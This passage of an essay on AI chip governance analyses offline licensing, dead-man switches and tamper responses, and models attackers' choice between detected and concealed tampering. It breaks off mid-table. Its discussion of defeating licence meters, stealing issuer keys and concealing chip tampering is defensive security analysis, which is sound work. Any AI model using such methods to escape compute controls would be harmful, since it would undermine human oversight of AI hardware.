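CNAS compares these licences to the product keys that unlock proprietary software, and says some commercial hardware already uses them. But makers of commercial chips don't usually design them to withstand a well-funded attacker who has physical access to the hardware. CNAS considers making chips that can do so the main technical challenge, which would include physically protecting the circuit that checks the licence.

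Kulp and colleagues at RAND also proposed such a mechanism, which they called offline licensing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) follows them in dividing any such scheme into three parts: a licence that grants an amount of computing, a meter that counts how much the chip has used, and a throttle that limits or stops the chip when it has no valid licence.

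Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, works out in detail the simplest version he can, one that a manufacturer might add to existing chips through a firmware update. It runs as follows:

1. When the chip starts, it verifies its firmware and checks its memory for a licence. The licence is a small file containing the chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, all signed by the regulator.
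2. The chip accepts the licence only if the ID is its own, the licence number is higher than any it has used before, the allowance is a reasonable number and the signature is genuine.
3. It stores the licence number securely, so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and checks for another licence, and it does no more computing until it has one.

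The scheme is "offline" because the chip never has to contact the regulator. An owner could email the regulator a list of chip IDs and load the licences it sends back. The regulator can also stop a chip without contacting it, by not issuing the next licence.

A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock, so an allowance of cycles is roughly an allowance of running time. Petrie's sample licence grants 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days. Cycles are easy to count, and an AI chip probably has several clocks whose counts it can compare. If the counts differ, someone may have interfered with the meter, and the chip should then do something destructive, such as discarding the rest of its allowance. This is a mild tamper response inside a dead-man switch, since an honest owner whose chip had a momentary fault would lose at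 most a few days' allowance and could apply for more.

The design makes the signal hard to forge, but an owner could try to collect more licences than the regulator intended. Each licence covers a set number of cycles and has no expiry date, so the owner could save them up and keep running the chip after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for attestation that a chip has used its old licences before they grant more.

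Someone with smuggled chips could also apply for licences under false pretences. If the chips were intact and only the paperwork was false, no sensor on them could detect the deception. A regulator would have to find it by other means, such as a surprise inspection to check whether the chips are where the owner said they were.

In RAND's version, as Ansari describes it, a GPU whose licence has expired falls back to one per cent of its normal performance instead of halting. He notes that RAND compares this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for customers who pay. The fallback would make unlicensed chips nearly useless for large-scale training, since ten thousand of them would do the work of a hundred licensed ones, and a 30-day training run would take more than eight years. But an owner could still run small jobs, such as tests to find out why the renewal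 had failed, so losing a licence through no fault of their own would be less disruptive than if the chips halted.

### Thousands of switches on one chip

A firmware lock leaves an attacker only a few places to concentrate on. Petrie's 2025 design is meant to remove this weakness by spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each with its own dead-man switch. Every block controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data. If a block has no current authorisation, it stops performing its operation and the chip's results become useless.

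Each block starts with an allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on. The block generates a nonce, a random number meant for one use, and the chip sends it to the licence issuer, probably through the chip's owner. The issuer signs a licence for that nonce. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. A licence for an old nonce does not work, and even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches an earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵.

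Like the vigilance control on a train, the chip's nonce requires a fresh response each time. It also prevents owners from saving up licences, because nobody can sign a nonce before the block generates it.

The blocks are small. Petrie estimates that checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, which brings each block to somewhat under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

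In the main version of the design, the blocks hold only the issuer's public key, which is not secret, so an attacker gains nothing by reading it and the chip has nothing to erase. The protection comes from the number of blocks and from placing the security circuits beside the circuits they control, so that an attempt to disable a security circuit is likely to damage the circuit it controls. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on a chip without causing this damage, then repeat the work on each additional chip.

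Suppose the attacker needs to get past all 10,000 blocks and succeeds with each one 99.9 per cent of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting past all of them is about 1 in 22,000. But if every block had the same design flaw, the attempts wouldn't be independent, and one method might work on all of them. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block on each chip, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none.

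Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors would be enough. Based on experience with smartcards and payment terminals, he thinks that protecting such a small circuit against well-equipped attackers takes additional space, which the estimate leaves out. This objection to the number is reasonable, but it matters less for the design, because blocks five times as large would still occupy only 2.5 per cent of an H100. It is harder to answer his other concern, that the blocks are exposed all over the chip with no single protective boundary around them.

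An attacker could also target the licence issuer rather than the chips. With stolen signing keys, the attacker could issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy of the keys would permanently disable all the chips that depended on them. Petrie proposes keeping the keys in certified security modules, with encrypted backups in several places, and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the keys. A security module may erase its keys when it senses tampering, so without backups a false alarm at the issuer could stop chips all over the world.

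None of this hardware is ready. In April 2026, Ansari rated hardware off-switches, remote disablement and hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D". He rated remote licensing that builds on the security features of current commercial chips as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. That rating does not cover chips that must resist a state with physical access to them. He rated the political feasibility of remote disablement a step lower than "requires R&D", as "speculative", because many states would object to a foreign power controlling the switch.

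Firmware licensing has also moved more slowly than Petrie hoped. In April 2024 he thought that a proof of concept might take three months and that, in the best case, the technology could be deployed within a year.

### The "all OK" signal

The signal can also come from the accelerator. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that each accelerator could frequently send an "all OK" message, and that someone should investigate any accelerator that misses its schedule. This is meant to keep anyone from trusting an accelerator after an attacker has compromised it. A chip that has erased its signing key can no longer sign the message, so it misses its schedule and prompts an investigation.

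Here silence leads to an investigation rather than an automatic shutdown, so a person can find out whether the cause was an attack, a fault or a bad cable. This takes a lot of work if faults are common. If one accelerator in a thousand goes silent on a typical day because of a fault or a network problem, and one in a million because of tampering, investigators would look into about a thousand false alarms for every real case. A dead-man switch with no grace period would shut down all thousand of the machines behind those false alarms. Investigators might clear most of them with a phone call, but they would need physical access to the rest, which is possible in a declared data centre but not in a smuggler's warehouse.

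An "all OK" signal also doesn't stop an attacker from using the chip in the meantime. The same report describes a way to combine reporting with control, in which firmware requires occasional authorisation and the issuer grants it only after auditors have received evidence that the owner is following the rules. If that evidence didn't arrive, the chip would stop working, but only once its current licence had run out.

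### How long a licence should last

The length of the licence determines how long a diverted chip keeps working. Suppose the owner renews a 30-day licence on the day it expires. If someone diverts the chip at a random moment, the time left on the licence is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 days, so the chip keeps working for 15 days on average. In general, with a licence of length *L*, the new holder can use the chip for an average of *L*/2.

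Shorter licences reduce this, but they also leave honest users with less time if the licensing service fails. If licences last *L* days and their expiry dates are spread evenly, an outage of *H* days, where *H* is no longer than *L*, will stop a fraction *H*/*L* of honest users' chips by the time it ends. The table compares three licence lengths during a three-day outage. Its last column assumes that the issuer takes 90 days to learn of the diversion and keeps renewing the licence until then.

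| Licence length | Average use after diversion | Honest chips stopped by a three-day outage | Average use if the issuer learns after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 10% | 105 days |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 43% | 93.5 days |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 100% | 90.5 days |

The last column shows that a short licence achieves little when the issuer is slow to notice. Cutting the licence from 30 days to one saves 14.5 days out of 105, but it also means that a three-day outage stops everyone. An issuer in that position would do better to work on finding out sooner where its chips are.

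Owners can make outages less disruptive by renewing licences early. If they renew a 20-day licence every ten days, they have between 10 and 20 days left at any time. A diverted chip still works for 15 days on average, the same as with a 30-day licence renewed at the last moment, but only an outage of more than ten days would stop an honest owner's chip. Under the 30-day scheme, a ten-day outage would stop a third of chips. Early renewal relies on the service working normally most of the time, however, and an enemy could try to keep it down for longer. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, along with emergency channels such as satellite links or even couriers carrying storage devices.

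The 15-day average also assumes that the chip stays switched on. In both of Petrie's designs, a chip loses its remaining allowance when it loses power. Under the firmware scheme, an owner may have spare licences stored on the chip. The embedded-block design has no such reserve, so a thief who had to unplug the chip to take it away would get no use out of it. Someone who took over a running data centre would get the 15 days, as would a licensed owner who started breaking the rules.

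Honest owners also lose their allowance in a power cut. After a restart, a data centre with 10,000 chips, each containing 10,000 blocks, would need 100 million new signatures before it could work normally. If the power failed while the licence issuer was out of service, the chips would stay off until the issuer returned, however long their licences had been.

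## Does shutdown reward concealment? The argument and the objections

Unlike a dead-man switch, a tamper response works only if the device detects the attacker, which is why it might reward concealment. The argument has four premises:

1. Attackers can choose between cheap methods that the device will probably detect and expensive methods that it will probably miss.
2. Automatic shutdown makes detected attempts worthless, or costly.
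3. Attackers who carry on therefore put their effort into methods that the device misses.
4. Undetected tampering does more harm than detected tampering, because other people go on trusting the device.

Even if all four are true, shutdown doesn't necessarily increase total harm, because it also makes some attempts fail and deters some attackers. The net result depends on the sizes of these effects, so it helps to put in some numbers.

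### Denial and penalty

A tamper response can deny an attacker what they wanted or penalize them for trying. A stolen security module that erases its keys denies them to the thief. A penalty leaves the attacker worse off than if the attempt had simply failed. A chip that permanently disables itself penalizes an owner who tampers with it, because the owner loses a chip they paid for.

Suppose success is worth *V* to the attacker, the attempt costs *c*, the device detects it with probability *d*, and detection costs the attacker a further *L*. If the response always works in time, the attacker can expect on average:

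(1 − *d*)*V* − *dL* − *c*

In an example with invented numbers, *V* is 100. A loud method costs 5, and the device detects it 80 per cent of the time. A quiet method costs 30, and the device detects it 20 per cent of the time. If the device does not respond to tampering, the attacker gets the full 100 either way and pays only for the method.

| Response | Loud method pays | Quiet method pays | Attacker chooses |
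|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 70 | Loud |
| Denial alone (*L* = 0) | 15 | 50 | Quiet |
| Denial and a penalty of 40 | −17 | 42 | Quiet |
| The same, with quiet tampering detected 60% of the time | −17 | −14 | Neither |

If the hardware doesn't respond to tampering, the attacker has no reason to pay for the quiet method. Under denial, only undetected attempts earn the attacker anything, so denial necessarily encourages concealment. But the attacker then earns 50 instead of 95, and one attempt in five fails, whereas every attempt succeeds when there is no response.

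A penalty of 40 has little effect on a quiet attacker, who incurs it only one time in five. At this 20 per cent detection rate, the penalty would have to exceed 250 to make quiet tampering unprofitable. Raising the detection rate to 60 per cent would make it unprofitable with the penalty still at 40. Under denial alone, the same increase in detection would send the attacker back to the loud method, which would fail four times in five but yield 15 on average, compared with 10 for the quiet method.

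The payoff can also be written as *V* − *c* − *d*(*V* + *L*), so denial works like a fine equal to the value of the prize, and a penalty adds to that fine. A penalty without denial gives a weaker incentive to conceal. If the chip destroyed itself only after the attacker had copied the key, a penalty of 40 would leave the loud method with a slightly higher payoff, 63 to 62.

Under denial, only the attackers with the most to gain have a reason to conceal their tampering. The quiet method costs 25 more than the loud one and raises the chance of success by 60 percentage points, so it is worth the extra money only if the prize is above about 42. Attackers with prizes between 25 and 42 do better with the loud method, and those with prizes below 25 do better not to try. Without a response, tampering paid for anyone whose prize was above 5, so denial deters attackers with prizes between 5 and 25.

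### Objections to the premises

The argument assumes that some attacker can afford a quiet method. In the example, the attacker stays with the loud method if the quiet one costs more than 65. The real cost may be too high for the best security modules, given that Staat and colleagues knew of no published attack on one. Shutdown also makes quiet methods more expensive to develop, because attackers have to practise and each failure may use up a device. If a chip costs $30,000, fifty failures cost $1.5 million. A state could afford that, and would recover the money if the finished method worked on thousands of identical chips. The first premise is therefore more plausible for a rich attacker with a data centre than for a thief with one stolen module.

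Sometimes an easy way to tamper with a device is also hard to detect. Train drivers in New South Wales defeated a dead-man pedal with the stick of a signal flag. Attackers with a method like that will use it whether or not the device has a tamper response, so the response doesn't cause them to choose concealment.

The second premise holds only if the device removes what the attacker wants. An AI chip that erased only its secrets, as the IBM 4758 does, could no longer prove anything about itself, but an owner who only wanted its computing power might not mind. This owner would lose very little by being detected, so the response would neither encourage concealment nor stop the tampering. Disabling the chip as well would fix this, but it would be more destructive. Saboteurs want the shutdown itself, so the most easily detected method of tampering would suit them best.

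One objection to the third premise is that attackers who give up on loud tampering may not turn to quiet tampering. They could attack the software, as Anderson and his students did successfully with the 4758, or bribe an employee, or buy chips elsewhere. They could also obey the rule. *Deterrence and avoidance* (Nussim and Tabbach, 2009) shows that improving people's legal alternatives reduces both crime and the effort people put into avoiding punishment. An owner who can get enough licensed computing therefore has less reason to tamper by any method. But a software attack or a bribe may be at least as hard to detect as quiet tampering.

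Concealment is also difficult to keep up. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, describes how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen saved money in 2000 by dismissing some of the employees who handled its shredding. By June 2001 its accountants in Houston were surrounded by Enron papers that, under the firm's own policy, they should have destroyed long before. He adds that a manager who tells subordinates to shred documents may keep a few herself to trade for leniency later. Quiet tampering across a data centre would probably involve many technicians, any of whom could keep evidence for the same purpose.

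The more chips an owner tampers with, the harder it is to stay undetected. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974, first published 1970) gives the chance that someone who offends *n* times is caught at least once as 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of detection each time. With a 20 per cent chance per chip, an owner who tampers with ten chips has an 89 per cent chance of setting off at least one response. To have an even chance of tampering with 1,000 chips undetected, the owner would need a method that each chip detects less than 0.07 per cent of the time.

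This is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants enough chips to train a large model, but it depends on two assumptions. One is that detections are independent. They may not be, because a blind spot in one chip is probably present in every chip of the same design. The other is that someone outside the data centre finds out when a chip shuts down.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what people would do if they knew about the tampering. A bank that learns a key has been copied will replace it, so detection greatly reduces the harm. A treaty partner that learns of tampering can stop believing the chip's reports and prepare for possible cheating by the other side. But if a smuggler has removed the limits from a chip in a country where no one can recover it, the forbidden computing will go ahead whether or not anyone knows.

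### When the switch does more harm

Let *H*₁ be the harm from successful tampering that someone detects, and *H*₂ the harm from successful tampering that no one detects. Without a response, the attacker in the example uses the loud method, every attempt succeeds, and the expected harm is:

0.8*H*₁ + 0.2*H*₂

Under denial, the attacker uses the quiet method. The 20 per cent of attempts that the device detects now fail. If the loss of the erased key is small enough to ignore, the expected harm is 0.8*H*₂. The switch therefore increases harm only if 0.8*H*₂ is greater than 0.8*H*₁ + 0.2*H*₂, which simplifies to:

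*H*₁ < 0.75*H*₂

So denial makes matters worse only if detection prevents more than a quarter of the harm. If undetected tampering does harm of 100 and detected tampering does 90, denial reduces the expected harm from 92 to 80. If detected tampering does only 10, denial increases the expected harm from 28 to 80.

The figure of 0.75 comes from the formula 1 − *d*₂/*d*₁, where *d*₁ is the detection rate for the loud method and *d*₂ the rate for the quiet one. If the device detected quiet tampering 40 per cent of the time, the attacker would still prefer the quiet method, but harm would rise only if *H*₁ were less than half of *H*₂.

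If detection removes nine tenths of the harm, it probably removes much of the attacker's gain too, which weakens the case in which harm rises from 28 to 80. A thief gains little from a stolen key that stops working the next day. If a detected success is worth 10 to the attacker instead of 100, the quiet method yields 52 and the loud one 23 even without a response, so the attacker would already be using the quiet method. Denial then reduces the expected harm slightly, from 82 to 80.

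With these numbers, the attacker would be loud without denial only if a detected success is worth more than about 58. If harm is proportional to the attacker's gain, denial increases harm only when *H*₁ is between about 58 and 75 per cent of *H*₂. Below that range the attacker would be quiet even without denial, and above it the harm avoided through failed attacks outweighs the harm added by the shift to concealment.

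The concealment argument is strongest when hiding the tampering harms others much more than it helps the attacker. For example, a government that planned to break a treaty openly within a few months might not care much about being detected, because it would have most of what it wanted by then, but a few months' warning could be extremely valuable to the other side.

The calculation so far also covers only an attacker with a prize of 100. Suppose instead that there are 100 attackers, with prizes spread evenly from 0 to 100, who again gain as much from a detected success as from an undetected one. Without a response, 95 tamper and all succeed, 19 of them undetected. Under denial, 75 tamper and 50 succeed, all undetected. Successful tampering falls by almost half, but undetected successes more than double. If the harm from a success does not depend on the prize, total harm rises only when *H*₁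 is less than about 0.41*H*₂. Counting the attackers whom denial deters or defeats makes the argument considerably harder to sustain.

### What economists have shown about punishment and concealment

Economists have studied a similar incentive in law enforcement, mostly with fines in place of shutdowns. They start from Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, which assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. Risk-neutral offenders, who care only about averages, respond to the probability of conviction multiplied by the size of the punishment. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a $10,000 fine then deters them as well as a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine, and takes far fewer police. Becker shows that the cheapest policy for such offenders is to catch very few of them and punish those very heavily. A hardware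 designer who followed this advice would connect a cheap sensor to a highly destructive response.

In Becker's model, offenders can't pay to reduce their chances of being caught. Malik's *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990) lets them do so, and shows that the highest possible fine is then not necessarily the best. Sanchirico explains why with an example. If the fine is $100,000, cutting the chance of detection by one percentage point is worth $1,000 to the offender. Doubling the fine makes the same cut worth $2,000, so offenders who aren't deterred will spend more on concealment. Beccaria made much the same observation in 1764.

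The effect appears in the chip example if the attacker can spend another 12 to halve the quiet method's detection rate, from 20 to 10 per cent. Under denial alone, the extra spending isn't worthwhile because it lowers the payoff from 50 to 48. With a penalty of 40, it raises the payoff from 42 to 44, so the attacker spends the 12 and succeeds 90 per cent of the time instead of 80.

Malik's result applies only partly to chips. Malik counts the money that offenders spend on concealment as a loss to society, but a government checking a treaty would probably be happy to see a cheat waste money. The government should worry instead that the spending gives the cheat a better chance of success. Economists also disagree about how bad avoidance is. Tabbach (2010), in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, argues that it can benefit society when the punishment is imprisonment. Destroying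 a chip is like imprisonment in that nobody receives what the offender loses, but avoiding this punishment leaves a tampered chip intact.

Heavier penalties still deter some people. Sanchirico points out that rational offenders have already chosen their best level of concealment, so a slightly larger sanction hurts them as much as it would if they couldn't adjust. In the original example, each extra unit of penalty lowers a quiet attacker's payoff by 0.2, and those who were barely making a profit will stop. A heavier penalty can't make a single act of tampering more attractive.

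However, it can lead an owner to tamper with more chips. Nussim and Tabbach show that increasing punishment or enforcement may increase crime when offenders can avoid detection. For example, this could happen if a quiet method is expensive to develop but cheap to reuse. Suppose tampering is worth 100 per chip for ten of an owner's chips and 20 per chip for another ten. Detected attempts fail, as before, and the loud method still costs 5 per chip. The quiet method now costs 730 to develop, plus 5 per chip. These numbers are again invented. The table shows the owner's most profitable choice at three levels of penalty.

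| Penalty per detected chip | Owner's choice | Chips tampered with | Detected | Successful | Owner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loud, on the ten valuable chips | 10 | 8 | 2 | 150 |
| 10 | Quiet, on all the chips | 20 | 4 | 16 | 90 |
| 40 | No tampering | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The small penalty makes the quiet method worth developing. Once the owner has paid for it, it is profitable to use on the less valuable chips too. The owner's profit falls, as Sanchirico's reasoning implies, but the number of successes rises from 2 to 16. A penalty of 40 prevents all tampering. In this example, penalties between 5 and about 32 are harmful because they are large enough to justify the quiet method but too small to stop the owner.

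Detected attempts also fall by half as successes increase, so a regulator who counted alarms would think the penalty was working. Langlais (2006), in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, reaches a similar result in an extension of Malik's model, where more repressive policies lead to fewer arrests but may increase crime. Even so, Langlais finds that the maximum fine is always efficient if offenders' avoidance responds more to the frequency of sanctions than to their severity.

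Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) examine how serious an offence becomes. In their model of price-fixing cartels, a higher fine leads members to spend more on avoiding detection, which can lead them to overcharge customers by more. The effect occurs only with a leniency programme. These models show that punishment can backfire under particular conditions, but they don't show that it usually does.

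Stigler had a different objection to uniformly heavy punishments. If a thief will lose a hand for taking five dollars, he writes, "he had just as well take $5,000". Under the principle of marginal deterrence, punishments have to increase with the seriousness of the offence, so that an offender always has something to gain by stopping at a smaller one. An owner who would lose the whole chip for an unauthorised repair has little more to lose by trying to disable its operating licence at the same time. Erasure limits the problem once the device has detected tampering, because the owner can no longer go on to something more serious. But it doesn't help beforehand, when the owner is deciding how far to go.

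Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, model offenders who choose among levels of a harmful activity. They conclude that some very minor acts should be legal. For a chip, this might mean not responding when someone opens an outer panel to clean a fan.

### Making concealment less effective

Designers can also punish concealment itself by making a device treat interference with its sensors as tampering. Sanchirico argues that such sanctions have a built-in weakness, because punishing a cover-up gives people a reason to cover up the cover-up. In theory, each further layer of concealment would need a heavier punishment than the last. Courts can't keep raising the punishment in practice, and a chip can't either, because it can destroy itself only once.

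He recommends relying more on measures that reduce what concealment achieves. The first example, under denial alone, shows why. If the cost of the quiet method doubles to 60, its net gain is still 20, compared with 15 for the loud method. The attacker still uses it, spends twice as much, and succeeds just as often. If the detection rate for quiet tampering rises to 60 per cent instead, the attacker switches back to the loud method, which succeeds in only one attempt in five.

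*Controlling Avoidance*, by Tabbach and Nussim, compares punishing avoidance afterwards with regulating it beforehand, for example by taxing it. It finds that regulation, where feasible, reduces the incentive to avoid detection. The secret, changing reflector settings in the radio detector already work along these lines, because they make practising on a copy of the machine less useful. But such measures mostly raise the attacker's costs, and for chips they would have to raise them a lot to change which method the attacker chooses.

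There is also some evidence that detection matters more than severity. Becker cites statistical work on seven serious crimes in the United States in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect on the number of offences than the punishment did. A company or a government might respond differently from the street criminals of the 1960s in that work. A cautious company could fear a rare but ruinous penalty more than the risk-neutral attacker in these examples does.

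None of these papers measures the incentive on AI chips. They are mostly theory about fines, cartels and cover-ups, and were not written with hardware that automatically punishes tampering in mind. AI accelerators don't yet have tamper responses, so there is no record of how attackers react to them. The closest existing field test may be diesel engines that lose power when someone interferes with their emissions controls. A laboratory could get some evidence sooner by giving teams of attackers prototypes with and without a tamper response and recording which methods they chose.

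### Letting owners report themselves

Another approach, which Kaplow and Shavell (1994) analyse in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, is to let people who report their own offences pay a smaller, certain charge. If a silent offender has a 20 per cent chance of losing 100, the charge for reporting would be 20. A risk-neutral offender then loses nothing by reporting, and the offence is no more attractive than before. Kaplow and Shavell prove that, if offenders are risk-neutral and examinations are accurate, this gives the same deterrence at a lower enforcement cost, because the authority doesn't have to examine people who have already confessed. They also show that the advantage remains when people dislike risk and examiners make mistakes.

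Their model leaves out concealment effort. Suppose the penalty is 100 and an offender can cut the chance of detection from 20 to 10 per cent by spending 5. Staying silent then costs 15 on average, so nobody in this position would pay 20 to confess. Sanchirico describes a later model by Robert Innes, which solves this by setting the charge for confessing just below the full cost of staying silent, including the cost of concealment. But people differ in how well they conceal things, so a charge low enough to make skilled concealers confess is lower than it needs to be for everyone else.

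Offenders may also confess to a minor violation to distract from a serious one. Sanchirico suggests this as one explanation for why the violations companies disclosed to the US Environmental Protection Agency were disproportionately minor.

Self-reporting wouldn't save much on tamper detection, because a chip's sensors have to run all the time whether or not owners report tampering. Kaplow and Shavell similarly note that nearly as many police would be needed at the roadside even if some drivers reported their own illegal turns. The main benefit would be information, because if an owner reports that a chip's key may have leaked, everyone else can stop trusting the chip, and the harm falls from *H*₂ towards *H*₁.

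An irreversible shutdown makes this harder to arrange. If a technician opens the wrong panel and the chip destroys itself, the owner has already suffered the full penalty and has nothing left to bargain for. If the chip survives, the owner may keep quiet for fear of losing it. If the response instead erased the keys but left the chip repairable, a regulator could offer new keys to owners who report promptly and let someone examine the chip. That would give honest owners a reason to come forward, while dishonest owners would have to submit to an examination or explain why they hadn't asked for one.

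### Losing the record of the attempt

A device that destroys itself may also destroy the record of what happened to it. That record would be useful even if the attacker got nothing, because a failed attempt contains information about the attacker's methods. Stigler notes that the chance of detection rises after each arrest, since the authorities learn the offender's habits.

In the first example, suppose that studying one detected attempt would let designers raise the detection rate for the quiet method from 20 to 60 per cent. About one attempt in five would give them that chance. Under denial alone, the improvement would reduce the quiet method's payoff from 50 to 10. If the device erases its sensor readings along with its keys, the designers learn nothing and the payoff stays at 50. But the attacker knows what they were doing when the device shut down, and can try something different on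 the next one.

A device can erase its keys without erasing this record. Sensor readings aren't secret, so a chip could store them in memory that the tamper response leaves alone, as the 4758 does with its program code. But the record may not be trustworthy if the owner is the suspect and has had the chip ever since. A signature would help, but the chip would have to sign the record before erasing its signing key, and the delay might let an attacker reach that key. A chip could instead send out signed readings at regular intervals. A regulator would then have a trustworthy record up to shortly before the shutdown, though the missing final readings might be the important ones.

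Without a record, investigators may be unable to tell whether a dead chip shut down because of tampering, extreme cold or a faulty sensor. This weakens the earlier objection that an owner who tampers with many chips will almost certainly trigger some shutdowns. In the example with the reusable quiet method, the owner tampers with 20 chips and can expect four to shut down. If the data centre has 10,000 chips and 5 per cent fail every year for ordinary reasons, those four would be among about 500 other dead chips that year. Finding them would mean examining hundreds of chips, and the owner may already have scrapped the four it tampered with.

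## False alarms and how severe the response should be

Most shutdowns may be false alarms, because attacks on well-protected hardware are probably rare, while cold nights, flat batteries and technicians' mistakes are common. The harm a false alarm does depends on how severe the response is.

### Five levels of response

A device that senses tampering can do anything from writing a line in a log to destroying itself.

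| Response | How to undo it | What a false alarm costs | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the event | Nothing to undo | Time spent reading the entry | Whoever checks the log |
| Send an alert | Someone investigates and clears it | The investigation | The owner or the regulator |
| Slow down or halt | A restart, a repair or an officer's clearance | Lost working time | The owner and its customers |
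| Erase keys | Reload them from a backup, or get new ones from a trusted authority | Lost working time, plus anything that had no backup | The owner and everyone who relies on the keys |
| Disable for good | Impossible | A new device and the wait for it | The owner, unless someone compensates them |

Commercial security modules use several of these levels. Thales' *Comparison of Destruction/Denial Actions* lists abnormal voltage, abnormal temperature and interference with the chassis as hardware tampering, for which the remedy is a reboot. Decommissioning a module is more serious because the owner has to restore its contents from a backup. Thales also explains that a tamper event locks one of its cards, and by default a security officer has to clear the event before the card works normally again.

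Customers can also set some modules to require a secret, kept somewhere else, after the restart. A thief who set off the sensors could not get past this step, but the owner would only have to send someone to fetch the secret. This gives much of the protection of erasure and is much less disruptive for an innocent owner. It is weaker against a very capable thief, who would still have the module's locked contents and could try to unlock them.

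Routine maintenance can set off the sensors too. According to Thales' *System Behavior with Hardware Tamper Events*, a customer may clean the air filter in front of the fans, but opening the panel behind it registers as tampering. Thales therefore discourages customers from replacing a fan unless they have good reason to think it is faulty. A false alarm is a small nuisance if a reboot clears it, but if the device were designed to disable itself permanently, replacing a fan would make it unusable.

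### IBM's revival problem

IBM's engineers had to decide what to do with 4758 cards that had erased their keys by accident. The card's sensors respond to cold and to loss of battery power, so leaving it in a cold warehouse or changing the battery incorrectly can erase its secrets without any tampering. Smith and Weingart thought such accidents were arguably inevitable, because a device can't easily delay its response until it's clear whether an attack has succeeded.

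IBM wanted to save hardware whenever possible, which meant putting cards that had erased their secrets back into service with new keys. A working card can easily replace its own key by generating a new pair and signing the new public key with the old private key, so anyone who trusted the old key has a reason to trust the new one. An erased card has no old key to sign with, so someone has to vouch for it on other grounds.

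Inspecting a card after it has erased its secrets isn't enough to show that it is genuine. Smith and Weingart feared that a well-funded attacker could open a card, modify it and reassemble it well enough to fool even trained analysts. They called the problem "basically unsolvable" and argued that only the secrets in protected memory can distinguish a genuine card from a tampered one, and the card has just erased those. An attacker can see everything that remains on a genuine card and build a tampered one to match.

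As a compromise, Smith and Weingart designed a procedure for reviving cards that had shut down. One component of each card would keep some secrets through the tamper response, which a trusted authority would use to recognise the card. They acknowledged that a dedicated attacker could extract these secrets and build a fake. Revival would therefore destroy all the secrets in the card and leave it without a certified key. The certification authority would then have to issue a new certificate, which could warn that the card had been revived and was only "allegedly" untampered.

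The product's support team decided not to offer the procedure because such a card was hard to authenticate and a mistake could be harmful. Although the 4758 only erases its keys, a customer whose card got too cold was therefore left with hardware that could never again prove it was genuine. Erasing keys differs less from permanently disabling a device than the table implies, because a device that must be trusted to be useful stays useless if nobody will issue it new keys.

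IBM's decision seems reasonable for a plug-in card, because replacing a card costs a bank less than recovering from trusting a tampered one. The decision would be harder to defend for expensive AI accelerators, especially if one alarm could affect dozens of them.

### The German health card's lost root key

The keys in a module can be worth far more than the module. In July 2009 the German electronic health card project, then in its test phase, lost its root key, the key at the top of a chain of signatures. Everyone who checks a card relies on this key. Secorvo (2009), a German security consultancy, reported in its newsletter that power supply problems had triggered the tamper response of the security module protecting the key, erasing all the module's keys. The operator had no backup, so it had to create a new root certificate, and several hundred sample cards needed replacing.

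Gutmann (2009), in *HSM outage causes root CA key loss*, pointed out that the system no longer had a key for signing new certificates or revoking existing ones. The damage was small only because this was a test. Kelm (2009) replied that the operators had been stressing for days that it was a test, though he still thought the loss was stupid. The company running the project correctly announced that its security mechanisms for root certificates had worked. Secorvo also recalled that a worldwide banking system had lost its root keys in the same way about ten years earlier, shortly after it started operating.

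Owners can protect themselves by keeping copies of their keys. Schiller (2009), in the same discussion, wrote that the operators of a root key for American universities had created it outside any security module and then loaded it into two of them. They also split the key into five shares, any three of which would recover it, and gave each share to a different person on a CD. With those copies, a false alarm in one module would do the universities very little harm. Secorvo warns that every backup gives attackers another target, although someone who stole only one or two of these shares could not recover the key.

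Backups can't solve the problem for AI chips that sign statements about themselves. A bank can safely keep its key in two modules because it owns both, but a key that identifies one chip is useful only if no other device has it. An owner with a copy could sign false reports from a modified chip. After a false alarm, the chip would therefore need a new identity from an authority willing to trust it, which raises IBM's revival problem again.

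### A hundred innocent owners out of 105

The share of shutdowns that hit innocent owners depends on how rare tampering is. Suppose a country has 100,000 AI chips with tamper sensors, and each chip has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year. In the same year, owners make five tampering attempts, all of which the sensors detect. The chips produce 100 false alarms, so 100 of the 105 shutdowns, or about 95 per cent, hit innocent owners.

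This happens even though the sensors detect all tampering and an average chip would run for a thousand years between false alarms. If each chip checked its sensors four times a second, that would mean only one false alarm in about 126 billion checks. For even half of the shutdowns to be genuine, the yearly false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.005 per cent, or one chip in 20,000.

Putting many chips in one enclosure makes each false alarm more expensive. With 72 chips in each enclosure, about as many as a large AI server rack holds, the country would have roughly 1,400 enclosures. If each chip is worth $30,000, as in the earlier example, a false alarm that permanently disabled an enclosure would destroy about $2.2 million of hardware.

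The total then depends on how the enclosure detects tampering:

| Arrangement | False alarms a year | Chips they shut down |
|---|---|---|
| Each chip has its own sensor and shuts down alone | 100 | 100 |
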